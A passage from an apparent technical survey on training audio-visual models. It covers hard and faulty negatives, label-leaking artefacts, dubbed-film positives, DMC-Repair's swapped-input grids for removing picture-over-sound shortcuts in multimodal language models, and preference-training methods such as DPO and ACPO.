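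Negatives from different videos, as in Arandjelović and Zisserman's matching task, are mostly easy. This is because a network that recognises a violin in the image and a bark in the sound can reject the pair without using any information about timing.

Arandjelović and Zisserman also added motion information to the input of their single-frame network. Accuracy on the matching task rose from 81.9% to 84.7% with 25 frames, and to 84.9% with a single frame plus a record of movement between frames. However, the embeddings were no better at retrieving sounds and images. Arandjelović and Zisserman suggest that the network could now match changes in motion with changes in sound, so it needed to learn less about what the objects were. A cue can therefore improve accuracy on the training task without improving retrieval.

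For other uses, the encoders should learn timing. In *Audio-Visual Scene Analysis with Self-Supervised Multisensory Features*, Owens and Efros (2018) trained a network to predict whether sound and picture were synchronised, as Korbar and colleagues did. A negative from another moment of the same video usually has the same room, instrument and player as the positive. Recognising these features no longer helps, so the network has to compare the timing of the two streams.

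Korbar and colleagues call these hard negatives, and found that they work only after the network has learned something from easy ones. When hard negatives were used from the start, alone or mixed with easy ones, training went badly and the network was poor at detecting synchronisation. When they were introduced between the 40th and 50th pass through the data, the network got better at detecting synchronisation, classifying sounds and recognising actions. The best mixture was 25% hard and 75% easy negatives.

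### When the construction of a pair gives away its label

Arandjelović and Zisserman's network could often tell whether a pair matched without using the picture, because only matched audio always had its midpoint on a 0.04-second grid (the timing artefact described earlier). They fixed this by choosing the audio for mismatched pairs from the same grid.

An earlier version of their network had avoided the problem by accident, because random shifts of up to a second scattered the midpoints in both kinds of pair. A method that trains on synchronisation can't use this remedy, since the shift is what the network has to detect. Such a method must cut and resample its shifted and unshifted audio in the same way.

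Mismatched data can introduce a new shortcut of this kind if either the audio or the picture alone predicts the label. A simple check is to train one classifier on only the audio and another on only the picture to separate matched from mismatched pairs. If the two kinds of pair are equally common, each classifier should be right about half the time.

The batch of three clips meets this requirement by design. Each soundtrack appears once in a matched pair and twice in mismatched ones, so a click or a compression trace in the soundtrack alone doesn't help predict the label. A trace shared by both streams of a recording could still reveal the label. For example, if one clip was recorded on a cheap phone, its matched pair would combine poor picture quality with poor sound quality.

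### Why negatives leave a correlation in place

Even perfectly constructed negatives don't remove a habit that comes from the recordings themselves. Suppose half of all pairs are matched and the rest combine sounds and pictures at random. By Bayes' rule, the probability that picture *v* and sound *a* are a matched pair is

*p*(*a* | *v*) / [*p*(*a* | *v*) + *p*(*a*)]

where *p*(*a* | *v*) is how often that sound accompanies that picture in the recordings and *p*(*a*) is how often it occurs overall. Any feature of the picture that is correlated with the sound changes the first quantity, so the best possible classifier uses that feature.

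Suppose 80% of clips showing a police car have a siren, compared with 2% of all clips. If the model uses only those features, a police car with a siren is a matched pair with probability 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.02) ≈ 98%. For a police car without a siren, the probability is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.98) ≈ 17%. The ideal classifier therefore rejects genuine recordings of police cars with no siren sounding. This is the best decision for the training task, but the same association leads a model to detect a siren that isn't there.

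The contrastive loss has the same effect, because the best model scores each sound in proportion to *p*(*a* | *v*) / *p*(*a*). A batch might contain a silent police car, an ambulance with its siren on and a third clip without a siren. For the picture of the police car, the ambulance's soundtrack scores 0.8 / 0.02 = 40 and each of the other two scores 0.2 / 0.98 ≈ 0.2, so the model gives the wrong soundtrack a probability of 99%. This clip has a high loss, but no other rule based on these features does better across the whole dataset. Adding more random negatives changes neither *p*(*a* | *v*) nor *p*(*a*).

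A negative can discourage a model from using a feature only if that feature is the same in the matched and the mismatched pair. Time-shifted negatives meet this condition for many features. If every falling cup in the data is red, the cup is also red in the shifted copy, so the model can't use colour to detect the shift and has to find the moment of impact. But it can still use colour to predict which sound should occur at that moment, because shifting a crash doesn't produce an example of a red cup being set down gently. As with the shared codes discussed earlier, the model can solve the training task while its embedding still encodes colour.

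Unlike these negatives, positive pairs can cause errors in a model that relies on colour, because the colour can change while the label stays "yes". The recolouring experiments described earlier change the picture in this way, and dubbed films change the sound.

### Dubbed films as positives

A dub replaces a film's dialogue with a translation and generally leaves the music and effects unchanged. A dubbed scene is close to the restaurant scene with a different conversation, and distributors already make dubs in large numbers. In *Looking Similar, Sounding Different*, Singh, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained encoders on about 20,000 films and 33,000 television episodes, roughly 59,000 hours of video in total. About a quarter of this material had soundtracks in more than one language, with an average of 2.8 tracks per title.

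Each shot had two versions of the picture, made by cropping and similar changes, and two versions of the soundtrack, the second in another language where one was available. The loss pairs each version of the picture with the soundtrack from the other version. The picture's embedding must therefore end up close to those of both soundtracks, which also brings the soundtracks' embeddings close to each other. Since the soundtracks differ mainly in the speech, the embeddings should contain less information about the words.

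One eighth of each batch came from a single title, to provide hard negatives with the same actors, sets and voices. Pairs with changed dialogue therefore appeared in the same batch as both positives and negatives. A conversation paired with its own French dub was a positive, and the same picture paired with dialogue from another scene of the film was a negative.

A smaller, controlled experiment in the supplement to *Looking Similar, Sounding Different* used 748 films that all had English, Spanish, French and Japanese soundtracks. One model trained on English alone, with two altered copies of each soundtrack so that it received as many versions as the model trained on dubbed audio. Another trained on soundtracks from which a program had removed the speech. The table gives accuracy in percent.

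| Task | English only | Speech removed | English plus three dubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday sounds (ESC-50) | 52.7 | 57.0 | 58.7 |
| Events, from sound and picture (VGGSound) | 30.3 | 28.7 | 31.1 |
| Emotion in a voice (CREMA-D) | 51.4 | 48.9 | 54.8 |
| Number of people speaking (LibriCount) | 65.4 | 60.8 | 67.6 |
| Spoken commands (Speech Commands) | 47.1 | 48.9 | 49.1 |
| Language spoken (VoxForge) | 54.6 | 51.6 | 57.1 |
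| Language spoken (VoxLingua) | 25.1 | 22.6 | 22.7 |
| Actions, from picture only (UCF101) | 53.1 | 49.6 | 54.2 |
| Actions, from picture only (HMDB51) | 34.1 | 31.9 | 33.3 |

The dubs helped most with everyday sounds and with the emotion in a voice, where the words matter little. Removing speech also helped with everyday sounds, but it lowered accuracy on voices and on both picture-only tasks. Singh and colleagues suggest that a visible speaker with no voice on the soundtrack makes it harder for the model to coordinate sound and picture. Labeling such a pair as positive trains the encoders to match moving lips with silence. A dub changes the words but keeps a voice wherever somebody speaks.

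The drawback of dubs was clearer in the large models. In one comparison with equal amounts of training, dubs raised accuracy on everyday sounds from 82.0% to 83.1% but lowered it on spoken commands from 79.5% to 74.4%. Both of these models had a loss term that directly pulled the two soundtracks together. Without that term, dubs lowered accuracy on everyday sounds from 77.2% to 76.0%, so the benefit at this scale is small and unreliable.

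On the full dataset, accuracy on spoken commands fell from 83.8% to 77.1%. Singh and colleagues consider the loss limited because the model can still do the task, but its error rate rose by about 40%. The dubs may not be the only cause, because the dubbed model was the finished undubbed model trained further on only the multilingual titles.

Singh and colleagues also report that training with dubs gave record results for recognising a film's genre (64.3%) and its characters' way of speaking (47.6%). The model trained on the full dataset without dubs had already passed the earlier results on both, at 60.9% and 46.0%, so much of the improvement over earlier work came from other parts of the setup, such as the film data.

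For researchers without access to dubbed films, the team built a program that makes synthetic dubs. It separates the speech from the background, translates it, adjusts the timing and the voice, and mixes it back in. The results have audible flaws, such as missing room echo. These flaws should not reveal the label as long as each synthetic track also serves as a negative for the other pictures in its batch.

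### Pairs with the wrong label

The labels discussed so far were chosen deliberately, but ordinary contrastive training labels pairs automatically, by whether the sound and picture came from the same source, and some of these labels are misleading. Morgado and colleagues call a matched pair a faulty positive if its sound and picture are unrelated, as when music covers a weightlifting video. A faulty negative is a mismatched pair whose sound and picture would go well together, such as the picture of violin A with the sound of violin B.

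The loss gives too much influence to both faulty negatives and faulty positives. In the batch of three, violin B received nearly all of the push because it sounded so similar to violin A. A faulty positive's soundtrack is no more similar to its own picture than any other soundtrack is. If all three similarities for violin A were equal, its own sound would have a probability of one third. The pull would then be 0.67, about two and a half times as strong as before, so the least informative clip would have the most influence on training.

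To reduce the effect of faulty positives, Morgado and colleagues first train with the ordinary loss, then give each clip a weight based on the similarity of its sound and picture:

weight = *w*ₘᵢₙ + (1 − *w*ₘᵢₙ) × *C*(similarity)

Here *C* is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. In the tests, *w*ₘᵢₙ is 0.25, so the least coherent clips keep a quarter of their influence and the most coherent keep all of it.

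They tested the weights by replacing some soundtracks in the training data with random ones. The more soundtracks they replaced, the worse the encoders from ordinary training became, and weighting reduced this decline. When they replaced few soundtracks, weighting beat a version given a list of the altered clips, presumably because it also reduced the influence of unrelated soundtracks in the original data. However, the researchers set the curve using the known fraction of altered clips, which someone would have to estimate for real data.

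For faulty negatives, they replace the fixed labels with soft targets, which divide the credit for a picture among several sounds:

*T*(*j* | *i*) = (1 − λ) × [1 if *j* = *i*, otherwise 0] + λ × *S*(*j* | *i*)

The score *S* estimates how closely clip *j* is related to clip *i*, and the researchers set λ to 0.5. The force on sound *j* is now proportional to *T* − *P*, so it is a pull when *T* − *P* is positive and a push when it is negative. If the sound of violin B has a score of 0.4, its target is 0.2, and the push falls from 0.268 to 0.068. If the score is 0.6, the target is 0.3 and the push becomes a slight pull. The same mismatched pair can therefore be a strong negative, a weak negative or a positive, depending on its estimated score.

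Morgado and colleagues compared four ways of computing *S* from the model's own embeddings. The one that most often did best, which they call cycle-consistent prediction, gives clip *j* a high score if its picture fits both the sound of clip *i* and its own sound. They trained on 50,000 videos, then adapted the picture encoder to two action-recognition datasets.

| Training | Accuracy on UCF | Accuracy on HMDB |
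|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contrastive loss | 68.0% | 39.0% |
| With weights | 69.7% | 40.1% |
| With soft targets | 70.3% | 41.5% |
| With both | 71.6% | 41.9% |
| With targets based on true class labels | 73.6% | 45.4% |

Soft targets achieved about 40% of the improvement available from true class labels, which are unavailable in self-supervised learning. The tests measure action recognition from the picture, so they don't show whether the encoders depend less on spurious correlations.

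The weights could even strengthen such a correlation, because they favour clips whose sound and picture match associations the model has already learned. If the model associates police cars with sirens, a clip of a silent police car would lose influence along with the weightlifting video, although a model learns from such exceptions that the association can fail. A low similarity score alone cannot show whether a soundtrack is unrelated to the picture or merely unusual.

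### Edited negatives and inferred links

Some recent work constructs difficult negatives deliberately rather than relying on chance to produce them. In *JavisDiT*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) built a model that generates video and sound together from a text description. One component estimates from the text where and when each event should happen. They train it to produce codes close to the embeddings of real synchronised clips and far from those of clips they have made asynchronous.

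Their easy negatives combine a real video with sound that another program generated from the caption alone. For the hard ones, they edit one stream of a real clip by freezing the picture for half a second, pasting in a moving object, adding or removing a sound source, inserting silence, or playing part of the audio at half or double speed. These edits can test a much finer match between sound and picture than swapping in a soundtrack from another video can.

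Some of the labels are debatable, though. Adding a sound makes a pair negative, even though ordinary recordings often include sounds from outside the frame. Liu and colleagues also label a pair negative after covering 20% to 80% of the picture, while Singh and colleagues keep the positive label after masking up to half of the soundtrack's time or frequency range.

The edits could also create artefacts like the one on the 0.04-second grid. Generated audio may have a recognisable quality, and a shifted or frozen stream has a seam that an untouched one lacks. One precaution would be to make the same cut in both streams of some positive pairs, which adds a seam but keeps the streams synchronised.

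Adding the component raised the generator's synchronisation score from 0.130 to 0.150. The negatives may not account for the whole gain, because the model without them also lacked the rest of the component. The score is also a rough measure. In a test by Liu and colleagues, it ranked a synchronised clip above an asynchronous one 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Another line of work looks for faulty negatives caused by unlabelled events. In *Learning Audio-Visual Embeddings with Inferred Latent Interaction Graphs*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a clip labelled "train" in which a motorcycle can also be seen and heard. Training on that label treats the clip as a negative for motorcycle clips. They first train a model to estimate the probability of every event in each clip, then search those estimates for events that help predict one another. A further round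 of training pulls together clips whose events are linked in this way.

The links raised mean average precision, a measure of how highly a search ranks the correct clips, from 0.887 to 0.903 on one dataset and from 0.896 to 0.910 on another. The first dataset had only 391 test clips, and the reported setup used a single random seed, so the experiment needs to be repeated to confirm the improvement.

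Zeng and colleagues state that the links are not evidence of causation, and some look accidental. For example, the picture of a bus has links from a crying infant, frying food and rats. They keep only strong links that recur during training, but a correlation can be strong and persistent in the data itself. A link between police cars and sirens would probably pass this filter, and training would then pull the two closer together. Their test would not penalise this, because it counts any search result in the query's category as correct.

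## Training on swapped pairs labelled by the modality in question

Labelling swapped pairs by the modality in question directly penalises a model for relying on the other modality. If a trumpet plays over a picture of a cello and the question is which instrument can be heard, the label is "trumpet", and a model that answers from the picture gets the example wrong.

The choice of swaps matters because, in a careless set, the picture can still predict the answer well, or the mismatch itself can become a clue. Ma and Lin avoid both problems by training on the four-cell grid from their diagnostic, a method they call DMC-Repair (DMC stands for designated-modality counterfactuals).

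### Labelling the grid

As in the diagnostic, two samples with the same question and different answers give four combinations of image and audio. Each of these cells takes the answer of the sample that supplied its designated modality. For a cello sample and a trumpet sample, the labels are:

| Picture | Sound | "Is there a cello sound?" | "Is there a cello in the entire video?" |
|---|---|---|---|
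| Cello | Cello | Yes | Yes |
| Cello | Trumpet | No | Yes |
| Trumpet | Cello | Yes | No |
| Trumpet | Trumpet | No | No |

For the question about the sound, the picture of the cello occurs once with "yes" and once with "no", and so does the picture of the trumpet. The two matched cells also have one "yes" and one "no", as do the two mismatched cells. In symbols,

Pr(yes | picture) = Pr(yes | matched or not) = ½

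The sound, by contrast, determines the label completely. In the two original samples alone, the picture would predict the label just as well.

The answer can still be worked out from the picture and whether the sound matches it, since it is "yes" for a matched cello picture or a mismatched trumpet picture. A model could use this rule if it can detect a mismatch without recognising the instrument, perhaps from traces of the same room or recording equipment. But the rule is roundabout, and learning to hear whether a cello is playing is probably easier.

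Questions about the picture use the same kind of grid with the roles reversed. A model trained only on questions about sound could learn to ignore pictures altogether. When the training data includes both kinds of question, the same picture can determine one answer and be irrelevant to another, so the model has to use the question to select the relevant stream.

### Training on the answer alone

A swapped cell has a correct answer but no written explanation, so Ma and Lin train only on the answer. As in the diagnostic, they score each possible answer before the model has written anything. The score *s*(*y*) of a candidate answer *y* is the average log-probability of its tokens, the words or parts of words that the model produces one at a time. Averaging avoids penalizing long answers for their length.

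Let *y*\* be the correct answer for a cell and *ȳ* the other answer of the pair. The loss is

loss = max(0, 1 − [*s*(*y*\*) − *s*(*ȳ*)])

This is a hinge loss, which falls to zero once the correct answer's score exceeds the other's by 1. For one-token answers, a difference of 1 makes the correct answer about 2.7 times as probable as the other, and the difference in scores is the answer margin from the diagnostic, with its sign set so that positive values favour the correct answer.

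The model in the earlier worked example had margins of 4, 0, 1 and −3 for the question about cello sound. The loss for each cell would be:

| Picture | Sound | Margin for "yes" | Lead of the correct answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cello | Cello | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Cello | Trumpet | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Trumpet | Cello | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Trumpet | Trumpet | −3 | 3 | 0 |

Only the cello picture with the trumpet sound affects training, and training lowers that pair's margin until "no" leads by 1. If the other margins stayed the same, all four cells would then have zero loss. But the image effect would still be 2.5, compared with 4.5 for the audio, and the Shortcut Index (the image's share of the two effects) would be 0.36. Zero loss therefore requires correct answers in all four cells, but the picture can still influence the probabilities.

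The training data came from MUSIC-AVQA, after Ma and Lin had removed every question and media file that they used for testing.

| Questions about | Pairs | Cells per pair | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sound | 461 | 4 | 1,844 |
| The picture | 591 | 4 | 2,364 |
| Both | 984 | 2 | 1,968 |
| Total | 2,036 | | 6,176 |

For questions about both streams, the training set includes only the original samples, so about a third of all cells are swapped. The team started from the later of its two versions of Qwen2.5-Omni and trained for three to four hours on four graphics processors. They updated the whole language model in one version of the repair and used LoRA in the other, which trains small added components and here needed 148 times fewer trainable parameters.

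### Results on unseen questions

Before measuring anything, Ma and Lin set aside 257 questions as a sealed test. They used it once, after fixing the models and registering seven predictions, all of which held. On the 128 questions about the sound, full fine-tuning lowered the index by 59.9%, from 0.559 to 0.224. In conflict cases, the share of written answers that followed the audio rose from 42.8% to about 56.5%, an increase of 13.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.4 to 19.7).

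That last figure is not impressive by itself, because a model that always answered "yes" would follow the audio in half of the conflict cases. But a model can also fail because it doesn't recognise the sound. An invariant model should be as accurate on swapped clips as on matched ones, so the gap between the two scores is a better measure of the shortcut than either score alone. On the questions used for development, the starting model's written answers were right for 61.5% of matched cells and 43.1% of conflict cases. After the LoRA repair, the figures were 60.0% and 60.8%, so the gap had closed. Most of the remaining errors were probably failures to recognise the instrument.

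However, the picture still influences individual answers. On the development questions, full fine-tuning reduced the average absolute image effect from 1.275 to 0.343.

On development questions about the picture, where the ideal index is 1, the index rose from 0.71 to 0.87, and the irrelevant audio effect fell from 1.28 to nearly zero. The model therefore had not simply learned to rely more on sound.

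The same training cells also worked for MiniCPM-o 2.6, which has different encoders. LoRA training roughly halved its index on both the development and the sealed questions. The image effect fell by about 90% and the audio effect by about 20%, so the model also became slightly less sensitive to sound.

### From instruments to everyday sounds

A model might reduce its index by learning the instruments in the training data. To test this, Ma and Lin ran the repaired model, without further training, on 104 AVQA questions that ask whether a given object is the main source of an everyday sound.

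| | Audio effect | Image effect | Shortcut Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen2.5-Omni | 2.91 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| Starting model | 1.56 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| After the repair | 1.52 | 0.32 | 0.22 |

The repair reduced the image effect by 62% and left the audio effect almost unchanged. The model also wrote out its answers to 40 of the questions. In conflict cases, the share of these answers that followed the audio rose from 44.4% to 62.5%. Since the training data contained only music, this is good evidence that the model learned something about choosing between streams.

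The improvement looks larger when measured from the starting model than it would from the original Qwen2.5-Omni, whose index on these questions was already 0.29. The repaired model is less influenced by the picture than the original, but its audio effect is also only about half the original's.

Accuracy on matched AVQA clips also rose, from 68.3% to 82.2%. Some of this gain may come from practice with the test format. The starting model had learned to write an explanation before answering, but the repair trains it to answer immediately, and this test scores immediate answers. On the music questions, accuracy on matched clips rose from 64.2% to 72.3% when the fully fine-tuned model answered immediately, but the LoRA version's accuracy did not rise when it wrote out its reasoning. The repair also raised accuracy on AVHBench's questions about sound.

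### What happens without the full grid

If the argument for the grid is right, leaving out part of it should bring the shortcut back. Ma and Lin used LoRA to train on three incomplete versions of the grid, then compared the results on the sealed questions with those from the full grid. "Unreadable" means their program could not extract a "yes" or "no" from the output.

| Training data | Shortcut Index | Answers that follow the sound | Answers that follow the picture | Unreadable |
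|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.56 | 42.8% | 56.6% | 0.6% |
| Full grid | 0.21 | 61.3% | 30.5% | 8.2% |
| One swap per pair | 0.28 | 45.1% | 36.9% | 18.0% |
| An input removed instead of swapped | 0.40 | 43.8% | 41.6% | 14.6% |
| Swapped cells labelled as mismatches | 0.42 | 33.6% | 29.9% | 36.5% |

Modality dropout removes an input during training. When the picture is removed, the model has to answer from the sound. But the model can still do well in training by using the picture whenever there is one and the sound otherwise. This rule is right on every matched clip and every clip without a picture. It fails only when the picture and the sound disagree, and modality dropout never produces such clips. The method can therefore teach a model to recognise sounds without teaching it to rely on them when the picture is misleading.

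Labelling swapped pairs as mismatches includes conflicts in the training data, but the label depends on comparing the sound and the image, not on which one the question is about. After this training, the model reported a mismatch in about a third of the conflict cases when it should have answered the question. Someone who asks whether a cello is playing needs a yes or a no. Reporting mismatches is useful for checking whether a soundtrack is genuine, and Wen and colleagues train models for a similar purpose.

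With only one swap per pair, the picture again helps predict the answer. If the training data include the cello picture with the trumpet sound but not the reverse, the trumpet picture occurs only with the trumpet sound, so its answer is always "no". Every mismatched cell in the pair also has the answer "no". Training on this version still reduced the index by about 80% as much as training on the full grid, but the trained model's written answers followed the sound barely more often than the starting model's.

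That result is partly due to broken formatting. Many unreadable outputs contained a clear answer inside a malformed tag, so the table somewhat understates how well these versions performed. When Ma and Lin left out unreadable outputs, the share of answers that followed the sound was 67.0% for the full grid, 55.1% for one swap per pair, 52.8% for mismatch labels and 51.1% for modality dropout, compared with 43.0% for the starting model. The incomplete versions did help, but much less than the full grid.

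Another control used only the original, matched samples. On the development questions, it lowered the index by 0.101, about a third of the 0.297 drop from the full grid with the same smaller dataset and loss. The index fell even though the picture predicts every label in this control, possibly because extra training strengthened the audio effect, which would lower the image's share even if the picture's effect stayed the same. The written answers did not improve. They followed the audio in 38.5% of conflict cases, compared with 43.1% for the starting model, and this difference could be due to chance.

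The choice of loss mattered much less than the data. Cross-entropy, which raises the probability of the correct answer without setting a target margin, achieved 89% of the hinge loss's reduction. The difference between the two losses is smaller than the spread among four runs of the hinge method with different random seeds.

### Rewards in place of labelled grids

Rewards for accuracy alone leave the shortcut in place, so Ma and Lin also tried to reward listening directly. They ran six variants of reinforcement learning for 1,000 steps each, using GRPO, a method that generates several responses to a prompt and favours those with higher rewards.

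In four variants, a second model judged the description of the sound and picture that the first model wrote before answering. Depending on the variant, the judge graded the description, measured how much it helped in answering the question, combined the correctness of its own answer with that of the first model's answer, or gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether the description was grounded in the input.

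| Training | Change in Shortcut Index |
|---|---|
| Judge grades the description | +0.019 |
| Judge measures how much the description helps | −0.002 |
| Judge's answer and model's answer both count | +0.005 |
| Judge gives a yes-or-no verdict | Inconclusive |
| Accuracy and format rewards only | +0.003 |
| The same rewards, with grid cells added to the data | −0.021 |
| DMC-Repair, for comparison | −0.362 |

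The judge that graded descriptions increased the image effect and left the audio effect unchanged. Its visual and audio marks counted equally, but it awarded the visual mark about three times as often, so the model received more reward for describing the picture. The next two judge rewards in the table increased both effects. The yes-or-no judge had results for only 31 questions, too few to draw a conclusion.

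Ma and Lin also checked a reward closer to the definition of invariance, which a response would have received only if swapping the designated stream reversed the answer and swapping the other stream did not. They checked four responses to each of 179 prompts, and none qualified. As in the diagnostic, the reasoning that the model had already written largely determined its answer. GRPO learns from differences between rewards, so it cannot learn from a reward that is always zero.

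Reinforcement learning may still be able to remove the shortcut. These runs changed the index very little in either direction, so they may have been too short or too gentle to be a proper test. The variant with grid cells is the most informative, because its rewards did penalise answers taken from the wrong stream. Its improvement was small but larger than chance would explain, and a longer run with more conflict cases might produce a larger one.

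### Training after the repair

Developers usually keep training a model, so a repair is of little use if ordinary training undoes it. Ma and Lin trained the repaired model for a further 8,274 steps of GRPO. On the sealed questions, the average index did not change (95% confidence interval −0.024 to 0.023), and the share of conflict cases in which the answer followed the audio rose by another 9 points.

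The repaired model already answers from the sound more often, and ordinary rewards do not favour switching back, because both streams lead to the right answer on matched clips. A shortcut can survive such training for the same reason that the repair can. Other kinds of training might weaken the repair. In the still-image experiments described earlier, fine-tuning on data rich in a shortcut quickly brought the shortcut back.

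The index can stay stable even when the picture's influence changes. On AVQA, the picture regained some influence after the further training, with the image effect rising from 0.32 to 0.47. But the model also became more sensitive to the sound, with the audio effect rising from 1.52 to 2.04, so the index stayed almost the same, at 0.24.

### Ten swaps for every clip

Chen, Chakka and colleagues (2025), in *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others*, also labelled swapped clips by the modality in question, but did not build grids. They took 1,207 clips from AudioSet in which one visible object clearly makes the sound, covering 58 classes. They gave each clip ten replacement soundtracks from other classes, which made 13,277 videos including the originals. Every video came with one question about which class best describes the picture and another about which best describes the sound.

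They used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5-Omni on these questions and tested it on 658 other matched clips and 658 swapped ones. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Picture: matched | Picture: swapped | Sound: matched | Sound: swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 76.7 | 58.7 | 46.6 | 25.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, fine-tuned | 94.7 | 94.4 | 88.1 | 79.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 92.9 | 83.7 | 57.4 | 14.6 |
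| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.9 | 95.3 | 60.4 | 25.0 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that targeted training works better than making models larger. The improvement on swapped clips is very large, but not all of it comes from removing the shortcut. Accuracy on questions about sound also rose by more than 41 points on matched clips, where sound and image don't conflict. The fine-tuned model was trained on this task with much the same list of classes, while Gemini and Qwen3-Omni were not. The drop in accuracy from matched to swapped clips is a better measure of the shortcut, and it shrank from 21.4 points to 8.4.

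The composition of the training set may explain part of the remaining drop. Chen and colleagues copied each matched clip ten times so that matched and swapped examples were equally common. The picture therefore matches the sound in half of the training examples, whereas a random guess among 58 classes would be right less than 2% of the time. A model that can identify the sound gains nothing from this, but one that can't tell a motorbike from a lawnmower by sound can still reduce its training error by favouring whichever is on screen. Without the copies, the picture would match the sound in only one example in eleven. In Ma and Lin's grids, the picture gives no advantage because each picture occurs equally often with both answers.

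To check that the model had not just memorised classes, Chen and colleagues repeated the training with 29 of the 58 classes. On swapped clips from the other 29, accuracy on questions about the sound rose from 24.6% to 55.1%. Much of the improvement therefore carried over to classes the model had not trained on. Puzzlingly, accuracy on matched clips from the training classes rose only from 41.4% to 43.2%, less than half of what the full training achieved and below the model's 53.1% on swapped clips from the same classes.

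### Silence, captions and step-by-step reasoning

Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-Omni answered 54.4% of questions about the sound "correctly" with the audio removed, compared with 46.6% with it present, so it must have inferred the missing sound from the picture. After fine-tuning, the figure without audio was 16.2%. The lower score is an improvement, because a model that relies on the soundtrack has no basis for an answer when the audio is missing.

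Chen and colleagues then added "None of the above" to the options. When asked about the picture while the screen was black, the fine-tuned model chose this option 90.3% of the time, up from 10.9%. When asked about the sound while the track was silent, the model never chose it. They suggest that the model still infers the sound from the visible object. But in the test without the extra option, its answer matched the visible object for only 16.2% of the silent clips, so the picture doesn't seem to account for most of these errors. A simpler explanation may be that the model learned to always name a sound because every training example had one.

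Text can also mislead the model. When Chen and colleagues put a false caption before the question, accuracy on questions about the sound was 12.0% before fine-tuning and 28.6% afterwards. That is far below the 88.1% the model reached on the same kind of clip without a caption. The training had varied the picture and the sound but never included text that contradicted either, so it did little to teach the model to disregard a false caption.

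Asking the fine-tuned model to reason step by step lowered its accuracy on questions about the sound from 88.1% to 58.5% for matched clips and from 79.8% to 55.1% for swapped ones. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model describes the picture while reasoning and then answers from its description. This would explain errors on swapped clips but not the large fall on matched clips, where the picture supports the correct answer. Perhaps the model performed badly in the longer format because it had trained only on short answers. Reasoning interfered less with Ma and Lin's repair. LoRA training still reduced the index from 0.61 to 0.26 when they measured it after the model had written its reasoning.

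Chen and colleagues report that accuracy on questions about sound rose from 71.7% to 79.9% on AVHBench, which they had not used for training or tuning. Accuracy on whether sound and picture match stayed at 49.6%, no better than guessing. Each of their training questions concerns either the sound or the picture, so a model can answer all of them without comparing the two.

### Questions about both streams, and longer answers

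Neither method provides a label for a swapped clip when the question depends on sound and picture together, such as whether the cello in the video is always playing. Ma and Lin report that the repair did not harm accuracy on such questions, which rose from 50.7% to 53.9%. But each pair has one "yes" and one "no", so guessing gives 50%, and the starting model was too close to that for its accuracy to fall much.

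The answers are also short. Ma and Lin's training set has 42 possible answers, such as "trumpet", "left" and "three", and the loss requires a specific wrong answer to compare with the right one. A full description of a soundtrack can be wrong in many ways, and the other sample's description might be partly true. Like the diagnostic, the training leaves out movement.

The loss covers only the answer, so the explanation before it can remain poor. On AVHBench, the repaired model's answers about sound improved, but it left the audio part of its description blank in more than four out of five outputs. In one music example where the sound and image conflicted, it described a violin melody correctly but then answered from the picture. Readers therefore can't safely infer from the explanation which stream produced the answer.

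The results for DMC-Repair come from a single preprint of September 2026 and have not yet been independently replicated. The sealed test guards against tuning the method to the test questions, and the results on the second model family and on AVQA make a fluke less likely. But the same team built the grids, the diagnostic and the training method, and the main test uses the same kind of grid as the training data. A replication on ordinary video, with longer answers and another team's measure of the shortcut, would be more informative than a further reduction in the index.

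## Preference training with swapped and corrupted inputs

Ma and Lin's training compares short answers, such as "yes" and "no". Preference training compares whole sentences in a similar way, so it can also correct a model's descriptions of a soundtrack. The developer supplies a better and a worse response and trains the model to favour the better one.

### Two responses or two inputs

The methods in this section build on direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each training example has an input *c*, a preferred response *y*⁺ and a rejected response *y*⁻. The loss is

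loss = −log σ(β [log (*p*(*y*⁺ | *c*) / *p*₀(*y*⁺ | *c*)) − log (*p*(*y*⁻ | *c*) / *p*₀(*y*⁻ | *c*))])

Here *p* is the model in training, *p*₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before training, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Each log ratio measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of a response. At the start, both log ratios are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training raises the first log ratio to 2 and lowers the second to −3, the bracket equals 5. With β = 0.1, the loss is −log σ(0.5), about 0.47.

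DPO needs no separate reward model and does not require the model to generate responses during training. But the loss depends only on the difference between the two ratios, so it can fall even when the preferred response becomes less probable, as long as the rejected response's probability drops faster. *mDPO* (2024), a method for images and text, adds a term to prevent this.

On matched clips, DPO leaves the cross-modal shortcut available, because the picture supports the preferred response too. One remedy is to replace the soundtrack so that the picture supports the rejected response. Another is to keep one response *y* and compare two inputs, with the original audio *a* and an altered version *a*′:

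loss = −log σ(β [log (*p*(*y* | *a*, *v*) / *p*₀(*y* | *a*, *v*)) − log (*p*(*y* | *a*′, *v*) / *p*₀(*y* | *a*′, *v*))])

The picture *v* is the same on both sides. If training raises the response's probability by the same factor for both soundtracks, the bracket stays at zero and the loss doesn't change. The model can reduce the loss only by responding differently to the two soundtracks. However, this loss rewards a changed output without specifying the right response to *a*′. A contrast between two responses can specify it.

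### Noise and the objection to it

*OmniDPO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses two kinds of preference pairs. Text-preference pairs compare two responses to the same clip, while multimodal-preference pairs are meant to strengthen the model's attention to sound and picture. According to Baid and colleagues, OmniDPO creates the multimodal pairs by adding noise to the audio or video, then trains the model to favour a response more strongly when the input is clean.

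As mentioned earlier, Baid and colleagues object that a noisy input still broadly agrees with the original video. The model could reduce the loss by detecting hiss and lowering the probability of any description, without learning to tell a bark from birdsong. The training data would also contain no clips in which a dog is on screen and the right response names something else.

### ACPO's swapped soundtracks

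Baid and colleagues' own method, audio-contrastive preference optimisation (ACPO), adds such clips. They started with 5,000 videos whose captions mix sights and sounds, and had GPT-5 split each caption in two. For example, "A police car drives by, with its siren blaring" becomes a visual caption about the car and an audio caption about the siren. They then replaced soundtracks with those of other clips and built two kinds of pair.

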